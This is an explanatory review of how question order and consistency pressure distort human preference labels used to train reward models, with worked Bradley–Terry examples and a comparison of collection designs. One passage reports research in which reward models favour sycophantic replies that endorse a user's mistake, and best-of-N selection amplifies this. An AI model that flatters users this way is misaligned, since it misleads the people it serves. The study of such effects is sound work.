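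### Smith's four-order design

A retest that repeats the original form also repeats whatever order effects that form produced. In 1982, Smith proposed a design that avoids this by asking two questions, A and B, in two interviews, with four different sequences:

| Group | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B, A |
| 3 | B, A | B, A |
| 4 | B, A | A, B |

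Suppose question A is whether a chatbot's reply is harmful and question B is whether it is good overall. Of every 100 raters, 70 would call the reply good in either order, 10 would not call it good in either order, and 20 would call it good only if they had not just been asked about harm. For simplicity, assume that nobody remembers their first answers or changes their answers for any other reason.

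Everyone in groups 1 and 3 gives the same answers both times, but 70% of group 1 call the reply good, compared with 90% of group 3. In groups 2 and 4, 20% of raters change their answer about overall quality. An ordinary retest would include only group 1 or group 3, so all the answers would look like stable preferences.

Real raters sometimes change their answers even when the order stays the same, and groups 1 and 3 show how often. If 25% of the raters in those groups change their answers, and 35% of the others do when the order is reversed, the reversal probably accounts for the extra ten points. Smith noted that studying order effects within individuals this way requires certain assumptions, including that the first interview does not affect the second.

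Comparing groups 1 and 4 tests that assumption. Both answer A before B in the second interview, but they answered in opposite orders in the first. If their second answers differ by more than chance, something has carried over from the first interview, such as a remembered answer or an opinion formed while answering. Groups 2 and 4 would then also change their answers less, making the order effect look too small.

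Everyone answers both questions, so separating the effect of answering A from the effect of reading it would require another group that reads A without answering it. Smith also suggested repeating a question later in the same interview, in a different context, and having the interviewer reconcile any discrepancy. This could reveal what people think on reflection, but pointing out a contradiction also pressures them to be consistent.

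### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether a response reflects a preference at all before they train on it. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of response | What it reflects | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
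| Measurement artifact | A failure of the process, such as misreading the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it |

Four checks have been proposed for telling a stable preference from an answer given to stay consistent: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. The order check, as formally defined, swaps the two responses in a pair, so it would detect position bias but not the influence of an earlier comparison.

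According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit a person's related attitudes and predict what the person does. Consistency pressure can also produce the first three. A rater who has decided always to prefer the cautious reply will choose it again next week, under different wording and on related topics. The rater's behavior when using a chatbot for their own purposes would be better evidence, because consistency pressure is less likely to shape it.

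Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave the same reply from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This is not independent evidence for the categories, because the classification was partly based on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

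Some of these people may also have had a reason to change their score. PRISM participants first rated replies from several models together, so an ordinary greeting may have scored lower next to a warmer one. If so, the score reflected a preference among the replies on the screen, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a judgment of one reply alone.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. In a robustness check in the appendix, which uses a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%. That set may include different replies to the same prompt, which people can score differently without contradicting themselves.

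In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the researchers tested the effect of wording by comparing scores on three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Large differences were rarer for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor prompts (24%).

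### What the 18.6% figure measures

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. For this analysis, the researchers did not measure inconsistency with repeated or reworded items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

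inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to extreme, and a careful rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If that rater's scores vary about as much across random prompts, the ratio is about 1. A rater who gives all five a 90 gets a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent.

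The researchers then divided raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size and rated similar prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The scale's upper limit may explain part of the gap. Someone who considers nearly everything in a theme dangerous will give many scores near 100, so these scores cannot vary much. If the same person gives harmless prompts low scores, the random groups will vary a lot, and the ratio will be low. A strict rater can therefore look more consistent than a permissive one without having firmer opinions.

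It is also hard to tell how the 18.6% was calculated. In the appendix, the researchers simulate panels of five raters and compare their majority judgements with those of panels drawn from all raters. The judgement changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of judgements.

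The analysis still shows that the choice of raters can change harm labels, especially with panels of five, but not that the filtered labels are better. Raters' backgrounds explained little of their inconsistency, so the filter might not remove any particular demographic group, but it would remove more permissive raters than strict ones.

### Would a filter keep people who merely repeat themselves?

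This filter would favour raters who give everything in a theme the same score, whatever their reason. A filter based on repeated items would be fairer to raters who notice differences, but it would favour those with good memories. In the earlier example, the rater who remembered half the items agreed with themselves 84% of the time, and the one who remembered none, 68%. A cutoff at 75% would keep only the first rater, although both raters' original choices were equally reliable.

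Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a rater may consistently apply an unusual interpretation of "helpful". They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and showing the two in different sessions where possible. This makes raters less likely to remember their individual answers, but not less likely to remember the rules they used.

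Measuring a rater's consistency on only a few repeated items is also imprecise. The same guidelines call for at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. If a rater's true rate of agreement is 74%, the rate measured on 20 items will typically be off by about 10 points. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, each person repeated 200 items, and individual rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. Filtering a group like that on 20 items would select people mostly by chance.

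A developer could test whether a filter favours people who repeat their earlier answers by showing repeated items after different, randomly chosen items. If a rater agrees with themselves less often when the preceding item changes, their answers depend partly on context. Varying the time between repeats would also help show whether raters are remembering their earlier answers. Neither change would detect a rater who still follows a rule from the start of the first session, so the developer should also randomise the opening items. If raters who started with different items still answer differently weeks later, the opening items had a lasting effect.

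The developer would also need evidence from outside the ratings. For factual questions, they could check whether raters who pass the filter make fewer mistakes. For matters of taste, they could check whether those raters' labels better predict which replies they choose for their own work. If the raters who pass show higher agreement but do no better on either measure, the filter is probably selecting people who repeat their earlier answers.

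### Which answer should a developer train on?

These tests can show that an earlier question changed an answer, but not that the changed answer is worse. One view is that the answer a person gives in isolation is their uncontaminated preference. This fits the usual training method, which treats each comparison as independent, and the situation of a user who reads a single reply without having judged ten others. A developer who takes this view should train on answers to opening questions, or on answers given after unrelated items, and treat any shift caused by a related item as error.

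However, coming first can also affect ratings, and an answer given without pressure from earlier ones may still be poorly considered.

Others would say that a related question can make a judgement fairer and more thoughtful. The question about American reporters may remind people to be fair, and Smith suggested that an easier question about abortion may give them time to think before a harder one. On this view, a developer should show raters comparable cases together, let them revise their answers, and train on the final answers. This makes most sense for harm labels, where treating similar cases alike is part of the rater's job.

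But people who want to be even-handed can still settle on different answers depending on which question comes first. In the 1980 reporter experiment, most people treated the two countries alike in either order, but more of them said they would admit both groups of reporters when the question about American reporters came first. A developer who trains on the more considered answers still has to decide which comparison to show raters first.

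A third view is that there is no one true answer apart from a context. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that in many areas "the preference does not exist before the question". They cite the political scientist John Zaller's account, in which people hold a mix of considerations about an issue and base their answer on whichever are prominent at the time.

Smith's data offer some support for the idea that question order sways people more when they have no firm attitude. In a 1978 survey, interviewers asked about confidence in major companies before or after six statements about feeling powerless or ignored. Among people who agreed with three of them, 33.0% had a great deal of confidence when asked about companies first, but only 10.1% did when asked afterwards. Among people who agreed with all six, the share fell only from 12.1% to 6.2%. Smith suspected that many people in the middle group had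 no firm attitude and were easier to sway, but found only weak evidence for this. The most alienated people also started with less confidence, so theirs had less room to fall.

If answers depend on context, a developer could collect them in several contexts and train the model to predict how often people choose each response. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this defensible for constructed preferences, where choosing A in 75% of contexts counts as a weak preference for A. They object to doing the same for non-attitudes, because someone with no preference may also choose A in 75% of contexts.

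The developer must also decide how much weight to give each context. In the earlier example, 70% of raters called the reply good after a question about harm, and 90% did without one. Weighting the two equally gives 80%, but nothing in the answers justifies equal weights. For a chatbot, the developer could base the weights on how often users see a reply in each kind of situation. For a public rule about harmful content, people would first have to agree on what a fair judge should consider.

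## How much of the effect reaches the trained model?

An order effect in the labels matters to a developer only if it changes the model trained on them. No published experiment seems to have traced an order effect from human preference comparisons to a reward model. The evidence is limited to arithmetic, one experiment with labelled tweets, and experiments on other kinds of label error.

### A worked example

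Suppose many raters compare the same two replies, one cautious and one direct, and each rater's previous choice pulls on this one. The Bradley–Terry model then needs an extra term:

P(cautious reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + g × c)))

The variable d is the preference for the cautious reply that raters would have without any pull, and g is the strength of the pull. The variable c is +1 if the rater's previous choice was cautious and −1 if it was direct. The values used here, d = 0.4 and g = 0.5, are invented.

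Without consistency pressure, 59.9% of raters choose the cautious reply. With it, 71.1% choose the cautious reply if their previous choice was cautious, and 47.5% if it was direct. An ordinary reward model doesn't account for a rater's previous choice, so it fits a single preference to the overall percentage.

| Previous choices | Raters choosing the cautious reply | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|
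| No pull | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| All cautious | 71.1% | 0.90 |
| 70% cautious | 64.0% | 0.58 |
| Half cautious, half direct | 59.3% | 0.38 |

If every rater sees this pair just after a question about overdoses, nearly all the previous choices are cautious, and the fitted preference more than doubles. Shuffling the pairs prevents that, but it doesn't remove the pull towards whichever kind of answer raters choose most often. If they choose caution 70% of the time across the whole batch, about 70% of previous choices will be cautious wherever the pair appears. The fitted preference is then 0.58, still well above 0.40.

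Collecting more labels reduces random error but not this shift, which does the most damage when raters are almost evenly split between the two replies. Suppose raters slightly prefer the direct reply in another pair, and 47.5% would choose the cautious one without the pull. If 70% of previous choices were cautious, that share rises to 52.5%, and the reward model wrongly ranks the cautious reply first. In a clear case, where 88% would choose the cautious reply anyway, the pull adds about one percentage point and the ranking stays the same.

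The effect could also run in the opposite direction. If raters tend to alternate, as many did in Mathur and colleagues' data, g is negative. With g at −0.5 and 70% of previous choices cautious, the fitted preference falls to 0.18.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity and the day of the week. A rater's previous choice also fits the definition, at least when the comparisons are separate.

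They proved that standard training, given unlimited data, ranks responses by how often each would beat the others, averaged over the hidden contexts. With only two responses, the one that wins more than half the time ranks first. They also proposed estimating a range of scores for each response, because a wide range can be a sign of hidden context. This would help little if nearly all the previous choices were cautious, because the hidden context would then hardly vary.

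Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can amplify a small error in those scores. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows that under ideal training, an error in the score gap between two replies multiplies the odds of producing one instead of the other by exp(error/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the worked example, the error is 0.18, so the odds of the cautious reply rise by a factor of about 1.2 when λ is 1 and about 6 when λ is 0.1.

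However, the same training amplifies raters' real preference. With λ at 0.1, a real preference of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 55, so the chatbot would have become much more cautious even without the error. The error matters most where it reverses a close preference, because training then pushes the chatbot the wrong way.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports this kind of amplification for a different bias, raters' tendency to favour replies that agree with the user. The researchers tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, replies that endorsed the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it.

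The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. An order effect could spread in the same way, but only if it consistently favoured one kind of reply. If it favoured caution in some batches and directness in others, much of it would cancel out.

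### Models trained on labels from different forms

Kern and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of question order on a trained model. They trained a separate version of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each of their five forms. Each training set had 2,250 tweets, and they tested every version on another 750 tweets with labels from all five forms. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points.

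The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on examples labeled "yes" and its accuracy on examples labeled "no".

| Form used for training | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet for hate speech, then offensive language | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet for offensive language, then hate speech | 80.2% | 68.1% |
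| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The second and third rows are the best test of question order because their forms differed only in that. When raters judged hate speech second, the resulting model was 2.3 points less accurate at predicting it. For offensive language, the difference was one point, and Kern and colleagues do not count it as an effect.

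The gap for hate speech nearly disappears on another measure, the probability that the model scores a tweet labelled hateful above one labelled not hateful. That probability was 80.3% when raters judged hate speech first and 80.0% when they judged it second. The two models therefore ranked tweets about equally well, and differed mainly in where the cutoff between hateful and not hateful fell. A slightly lower share of hateful labels in training could produce that difference.

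The 2.3 points may also be partly due to chance. A different group of raters used each form, and repeating the training ten times on their labels doesn't show how much the result would change with other raters. Researchers could measure this by giving the same form to two groups and training a model on each group's labels.

The form mattered at least as much as the question order. The model trained on labels from the single screen was 2 to 3 points worse at predicting offensive language than the other models. Kern and colleagues found no form clearly best. The test labels came from the same five forms, so a higher score means closer agreement with those raters, not necessarily better judgement.

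### Deliberately swapped labels

To measure how wrong preference labels affect a reward model, Wu took 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and randomly reversed the recorded choice in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the altered data.

One outcome was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in the test data. Based on a fitted curve, DeBERTa's margin halved with 16.3% of labels swapped and Gemma's with 32.6%. The other outcome was pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance at 50%, when the labels no longer contained any information.

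Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check misses serious damage, but random swaps should shrink the margin even if the model still ranks every pair correctly. Suppose raters choose the better response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers that rate to 77% and the fitted gap to 1.2, just over half the original. With enough data, the better response would stay ahead until the swaps reached 50%.

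A smaller margin between scores can still slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training very slow if it gives nearly the same score to the responses the trained model is likely to produce. But developers commonly rescale the scores before training, which reverses any shrinkage that affects all scores equally.

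Changes in individual verdicts are better evidence of damage. Swapping 10% of the labels reversed DeBERTa's preference in 11% of test pairs, relative to training on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because the reversals that corrected errors mostly offset those that introduced them. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

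### Close pairs and best-of-N selection

Wu also compared swaps in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed its preference in 40% of test pairs after swaps in the close pairs and in 23% after swaps in the clear ones.

This is surprising because a swapped label on a clear pair contradicts the model more strongly. If the model scores one response 3 points higher, a label favoring the other carries a penalty of 3.05, compared with 0.69 when the scores are equal. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most of what the model learns. Leaving those pairs out instead of swapping their labels would help to test this.

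*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement in preference data is higher for complex or ambiguous prompts, so other kinds of error may be concentrated there too. If the paper's result holds up, it is a reason to worry about order effects, which probably change more choices when the responses are similar.

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the damage affected the responses a system would give. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. Selection improved the score by 0.335 when that same model also made the selections. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and was about zero at 50%.

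Pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. In *RMGAP* (2026), leading reward models ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, but even the strongest picked the best of four responses only about half the time. Part of that gap is expected, because the best response has to beat three others instead of one.

In the comparison that produced Wu's figure of 0.335, the model trained on the original labels judged its own choices, which favours that model. Wu also didn't train a chatbot on the scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models that did well in best-of-N selection lagged behind in reinforcement learning, so the damage to a chatbot trained that way could be larger or smaller.

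### Random swaps and order effects

The main gap in this evidence is that Wu imposed the errors at random, whereas an order effect may favour one kind of response. In the worked example where 70% of previous choices were cautious, the effect changes about 12% of the labels, close to the lowest rate Wu tested. About 8% change from direct to cautious and 4% from cautious to direct, so the fitted preference for caution rises from 0.40 to 0.58. Swapping 12% of the labels at random would instead lower it to 0.30.

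*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared swapping labels at random with swapping them based on response length, which created a bias towards shorter responses. When at least 20% of the labels were swapped based on length, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than the standard method it was based on. A method that handles random errors may therefore fail when the errors depend on a feature of the responses.

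Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the grades made almost no difference. Replacing labels with random ones did more harm. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. A shift that makes every preference look a little stronger can leave the preferred responses unchanged. Carryover is more worrying if it changes which kind of response is preferred.

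A second opinion may not catch such errors. *JABER* (2026) points out that when two judges share a bias, the second may approve the first one's mistake. The same could happen if two raters had both just made a run of cautious choices.

### What a direct experiment would need

Researchers could randomly assign raters to groups that start with different pairs of replies and then judge the same target pairs. One group would start with pairs where nearly everyone chooses the cautious reply, and another with pairs where nearly everyone chooses the direct one. Other groups would read the same opening pairs without choosing, to isolate the effect of choosing. Comparing two groups with identical openings would show how much the results vary from one set of raters to another.

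The researchers would then train several reward models on each group's labels for the target pairs and test their accuracy against labels from people who judged only one pair each. The effect might not show up in accuracy alone, so they should also compare how much higher each model scores cautious replies than direct ones on new prompts. They would then train a chatbot with each reward model and count how often it gave cautious replies.

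*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* offers a way to measure how much of the effect reaches the trained model, because the researchers knew the true value of every path in their driving game. They trained a reward function on each group's choices and checked how often it led to nearly perfect driving. Changing only the wording of the question improved the results, although each group had just nine people.

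The same experiments show why comparing labels isn't enough to judge the effect on a trained model. People who learned the partial return rule followed it more closely, yet the reward functions trained on their choices did comparatively poorly. When people learned the regret rule in one game and then judged another, their choices followed the rule no more closely than the control group's, but the reward functions improved. Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes the labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

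The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect a modest effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 64%, each group would need about 2,300 independent comparisons. If each rater judged 50 pairs and the correlation between choices by the same rater was 0.05, that number would rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 8,000 comparisons from 160 raters per group. Openings that lean strongly in opposite directions would make the effect easier to detect. In the worked example, raters whose previous choice was cautious differ by 24 points from those whose previous choice was direct, and about 65 independent comparisons per group would be enough to detect that difference.

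## Which collection designs reduce the effects, and what do they cost?

Some collection designs spread order effects across items so that the effects partly cancel out. Some try to keep one judgement from influencing the next, and others estimate the influence afterwards and subtract it. Researchers have tested few of these designs directly on raters, and hardly any on preference comparisons, so much of the advice about them comes from survey practice or arithmetic.

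### A different order for each rater

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. Mathur and colleagues recommended this so that the influence of the previous item would largely cancel out when labels are averaged. They did not test it, but their reasoning is mathematically sound.

Some recent projects randomize the order of items separately for each rater. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), for example, three raters scored 209 recorded sessions in different random orders so that they would not all be tired at the same point.

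Shuffling takes almost no money or effort, but it can make raters agree less, as it may have done in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the others may therefore drop some because of the order they happened to get. Shuffling also leaves in place any pull towards the most common kind of answer in the batch.

The larger drawback of random order is that it conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next comparison according to how much the model would learn from it. Eckman and colleagues call the two incompatible. They add that survey researchers have a method similar to active learning but rarely use it, partly because they worry about order effects.

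*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose both the comparison and the rater. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that raters choose the first response. This product is 0.25 for a balanced pair and 0.09 for a pair split 90–10, so 100 balanced pairs give about as much information as 278 pairs split 90–10. An algorithm that favours informative comparisons will therefore pick many close pairs, where an earlier answer can most easily change the rater's choice.

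As a compromise, the algorithm could choose 50 comparisons at a time, and the developer could shuffle them for each rater. The algorithm would then have to wait for a whole batch of answers before choosing again. An order effect in one batch could still influence which comparisons go into the next.

### Counterbalancing

With only a few raters, random orders can be uneven by chance. Counterbalancing avoids this by assigning the orders deliberately. The usual tool is a Latin square, in which every item appears once in each position. This one is for four items and four groups of raters:

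| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item also comes directly after every other item exactly once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) doesn't achieve this, because B directly follows A in three of the four groups.

Suppose raters score D two points lower when they see it straight after A. Only group 2 sees that sequence, so D's average falls by half a point. With one fixed order, the average would fall by two points if D came right after A, and otherwise not at all. The square makes the error smaller and more predictable, but does not remove it. It balances only which item comes immediately before, so an effect from two items back could remain uneven.

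Counterbalancing gets harder as batches grow. A balanced square for 50 items needs 50 orders, and so at least 50 raters who each judge the whole batch. Counterbalancing therefore suits a handful of questions or conditions better than a long list of items. For long lists, giving each rater a separate random order is more practical.

The closest direct test used AI judges. In *AMEL* (2026), three small language models judged 21 items in a single conversation, with their earlier answers still in the text. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. When positive and negative items were interleaved, the share showed no significant trend.

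The rise in the fixed order is weak evidence of carryover, because the items themselves became more negative. The interleaved order is more useful because it shows that balancing the order did not make the models' judgements unbiased. The models still generally shifted towards negative verdicts (d = −0.46). Human raters may differ, but the same limit could apply to them.

### Keeping related judgements apart

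Giving related questions to different raters prevents a rater's answer to one question from affecting the answer to the other. If one person judges whether a reply is harmful and another scores its overall quality, the second person has no harm label of their own to match or set aside. Split-ballot experiments support this, because answers to whichever question comes first cannot depend on the other question. But each rater still judges many items, so one harm label can affect the next.

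The main drawback of giving each question to a different rater is that every rater has to read the reply. Suppose a reply takes a minute to read and each of three questions takes 15 seconds to answer. One rater needs 1 minute 45 seconds to answer all three, while three raters need a total of 3 minutes 45 seconds. The developer also can no longer see how one person's answers are related, such as whether people who find a reply harmful also find it unhelpful.

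Putting each question on its own screen is cheaper, but earlier answers can still influence later ones because raters remember what they answered on the previous screen. Kern and colleagues' tweet experiment suggests that separate screens instead help by discouraging raters from ticking one box and ignoring the others. Raters with separate screens went through 100 screens to label 50 tweets, but Beck and colleagues found no sign that the extra screens made labels drift more.

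Hiding earlier answers stops raters from matching an answer they can see. The evidence comes only from surveys. According to Eckman and colleagues, people who are reminded of their answer from an earlier round of a survey tend to say it still applies instead of updating it. Raters can still remember a hidden answer, and in a conversation the developer can't hide the reply the rater chose.

Locking earlier answers also prevents raters from correcting mistakes. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a method for judging several translations at once that lets raters change earlier responses, and presents this as a way to limit order effects. It could work if raters notice that their standard has changed, but it could also encourage them to make their answers match. A developer who allows revisions should save both the original and the revised answers so that analysts can compare them later.

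Spacing related items gives raters time to forget. An article on PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports evidence that a previous item's influence weakens or disappears when more time passes between items. The survey evidence is mixed, since some effects have persisted even after many intervening questions. Spacing is also unlikely to help if a rater has turned an early choice into a rule.

Spacing out related comparisons limits how many of them one person can judge. If two comparisons on the same theme must have at least 20 others between them, a rater who judges 40 comparisons can see only two on that theme. The developer then needs more raters or a wider range of material for each rater.

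In a multi-turn conversation, the developer can ask for one judgement at the end, so the rater has no earlier recorded answers to defend. White and colleagues' experiments comparing rating an item with only seeing it offer some support for this design. But Hogarth and Einhorn noted that a single final judgement can give early information more influence, so the design may replace one order effect with another.

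Asking for a single judgement at the end of a conversation also produces much less data. Anthropic's early procedure yielded about four comparisons per conversation, whereas this design would yield one, and it wouldn't show which turn went wrong. It is also a poor choice when the rater will see an AI suggestion, because it leaves out the earlier answer that would record the rater's own view.

### Correcting labels afterwards

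Developers can correct for order effects only if they have recorded the order. Recording it doesn't prevent the effects, but it takes little effort. Eckman and colleagues recommend keeping what survey researchers call paradata, which are records of the process such as the time spent on each screen, the device and mouse movements. They warn that collecting paradata can raise privacy and ethical concerns. Order and timing are enough for most of the analyses described here.

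*Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) tested a correction for ratings. People are poor at using a rating scale absolutely, and judge relative to what they have recently experienced. The researchers had people estimate lengths, then used a statistical model to infer each person's impression from the whole series of answers. This reduced the error by more than 20%. The researchers could check the correction against the true lengths, but most preference comparisons have no correct answer to check against.

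*Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) tested a correction on real labelling work. Developers batch items so that workers need to read the instructions and background only once. But items in a batch can affect each other. A film review titled "Average In The Extreme" looks more positive next to one titled "Stack of Lies".

Their model assumes that a worker sometimes judges each item on its own. At other times, the worker ranks the items in the batch and labels only the top few as positive, with the number depending on how many positives the worker expects. The researchers fitted the model to labels from workers who had looked for inappropriate LinkedIn comments in batches of five, and used labels from trained LinkedIn employees as the correct answers.

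The model estimated that workers judged each comment independently 79% of the time. When they instead compared the comments in a batch, they usually called them all acceptable, and about a quarter of the time they picked out exactly one. The corrected labels identified 87% of the inappropriate comments, while a simple majority vote identified fewer than 80%.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, adjusting the share of votes needed to call a comment inappropriate. It achieved much of that gain, catching about 85%. The full correction had a clearer advantage when there was little training data. With only 100 batches of known answers, it was 96% accurate, compared with 89% for the adjusted vote.

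In simulations by Zhuang and colleagues, collecting more labels did not help an uncorrected majority vote, but they generated the simulated labels from their own model, which favours their correction. In their experiment, workers saw all five comments at once, so it provides little evidence about items shown in sequence on separate screens.

### Adding the previous choice to the model

For preference comparisons, the natural correction is to fit the formula from the earlier worked example, estimating both the real preference d and the pull g from the previous choice. *DIAL* (2026) similarly extends the Bradley–Terry model for AI judges, adding a term for each judge's tendency to favour the response shown first.

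*DIAL* also states that this works only if the order varies in a way that no set of quality scores could reproduce. If a pair always follows a question about overdoses, nearly every previous choice is cautious, and the developer can learn only that d + g is about 0.9, not whether raters like the cautious reply or are repeating their previous choice.

If some raters see the pair after a direct choice instead, the two effects can be estimated separately. In the example, raters choose caution 71.1% of the time after a cautious choice and 47.5% of the time after a direct one, which correspond to score gaps of 0.9 and −0.1. Half the sum of these gaps is d (0.4), and half their difference is g (0.5).

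In real data, raters who prefer caution will also have made more cautious choices before, so a stable preference can look like an effect of earlier choices. Suppose half the raters choose caution 80% of the time, half choose it 40% of the time, and no choice affects the next. Across all raters, 67% of choices that follow a cautious choice are cautious, compared with 50% of those that follow a direct one. Fitting the model to these data would give a pull of about 0.35, although the true pull is zero.

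Adding a term for each rater's general preference helps, but 20 choices per person give only a rough estimate of it. It is safer to group choices by the pair the rater saw just before, regardless of what they chose in it, and compare the groups. The developer assigns that pair at random, so the comparison doesn't depend on the rater's tastes.

A developer who cannot randomise a whole collection can randomise a small part of it, estimate g there, and use that estimate to correct the rest. Suppose the main data match the earlier case, where 70% of previous choices were cautious and the uncorrected preference was 0.58. With 150 randomised comparisons after each kind of previous choice, the estimate of g would typically fall between 0.26 and 0.74, and the corrected preference between 0.33 and 0.47. The range for the corrected preference includes the true value of 0.40 but not the uncorrected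 0.58.

An estimate of the effect from one part of the collection can be used for another part only if the effect is about the same in both. An estimate from medical questions may be wrong for jokes, and one from a short session may be wrong for a full working day.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it acts on | Evidence | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random orders | Errors shared by all raters | Arithmetic, no direct test | Pull towards the batch's most common answer | Conflict with active learning, lower agreement |
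| Counterbalancing | Uneven orders in small groups | One test on AI judges | Bias that is the same in every order | Many orders needed for long batches |
| Different raters for related questions | Answers to related questions | Survey experiments | Carryover between items | Repeated reading, no view of one person's full answers |
| One question per screen | Overlooked options | Direct test on tweets | Memory of earlier answers | Twice as many screens for two questions |
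| Hiding earlier answers | Matching a visible answer | Survey practice only | Remembered answers and rules | Raters cannot correct mistakes |
| Spacing related items | Items still fresh in the mind | Mixed, mostly from surveys | Rules adopted early | Fewer related items per rater |
| One judgement at the end | Commitment to interim answers | Laboratory experiments | Influence of early impressions | Far fewer labels |
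| Recording the order | Nothing by itself | Needed for any correction | All the effects | Storage, some loss of privacy |
| Term for the previous answer | Average carryover | Related corrections worked for lengths and batches | Effects the model does not describe | Varied orders and more data |
| Small randomised sample | Bias in the remaining data | Indirect | Differences between the sample and the rest | Comparisons spent on measurement |

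A developer with little money should start by using separate random orders and recording them. Both steps are cheap, and the statistical corrections depend on them. Giving related questions to different raters is the strongest protection against carryover between those questions, but its cost makes it better suited to a small, important dataset than to a large, routine one.

### When context improves a judgement

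Separating judgements can also remove useful context. A rater who has seen several replies knows better what a good one looks like, and comparing replies side by side can show differences that raters miss when they judge each reply separately.

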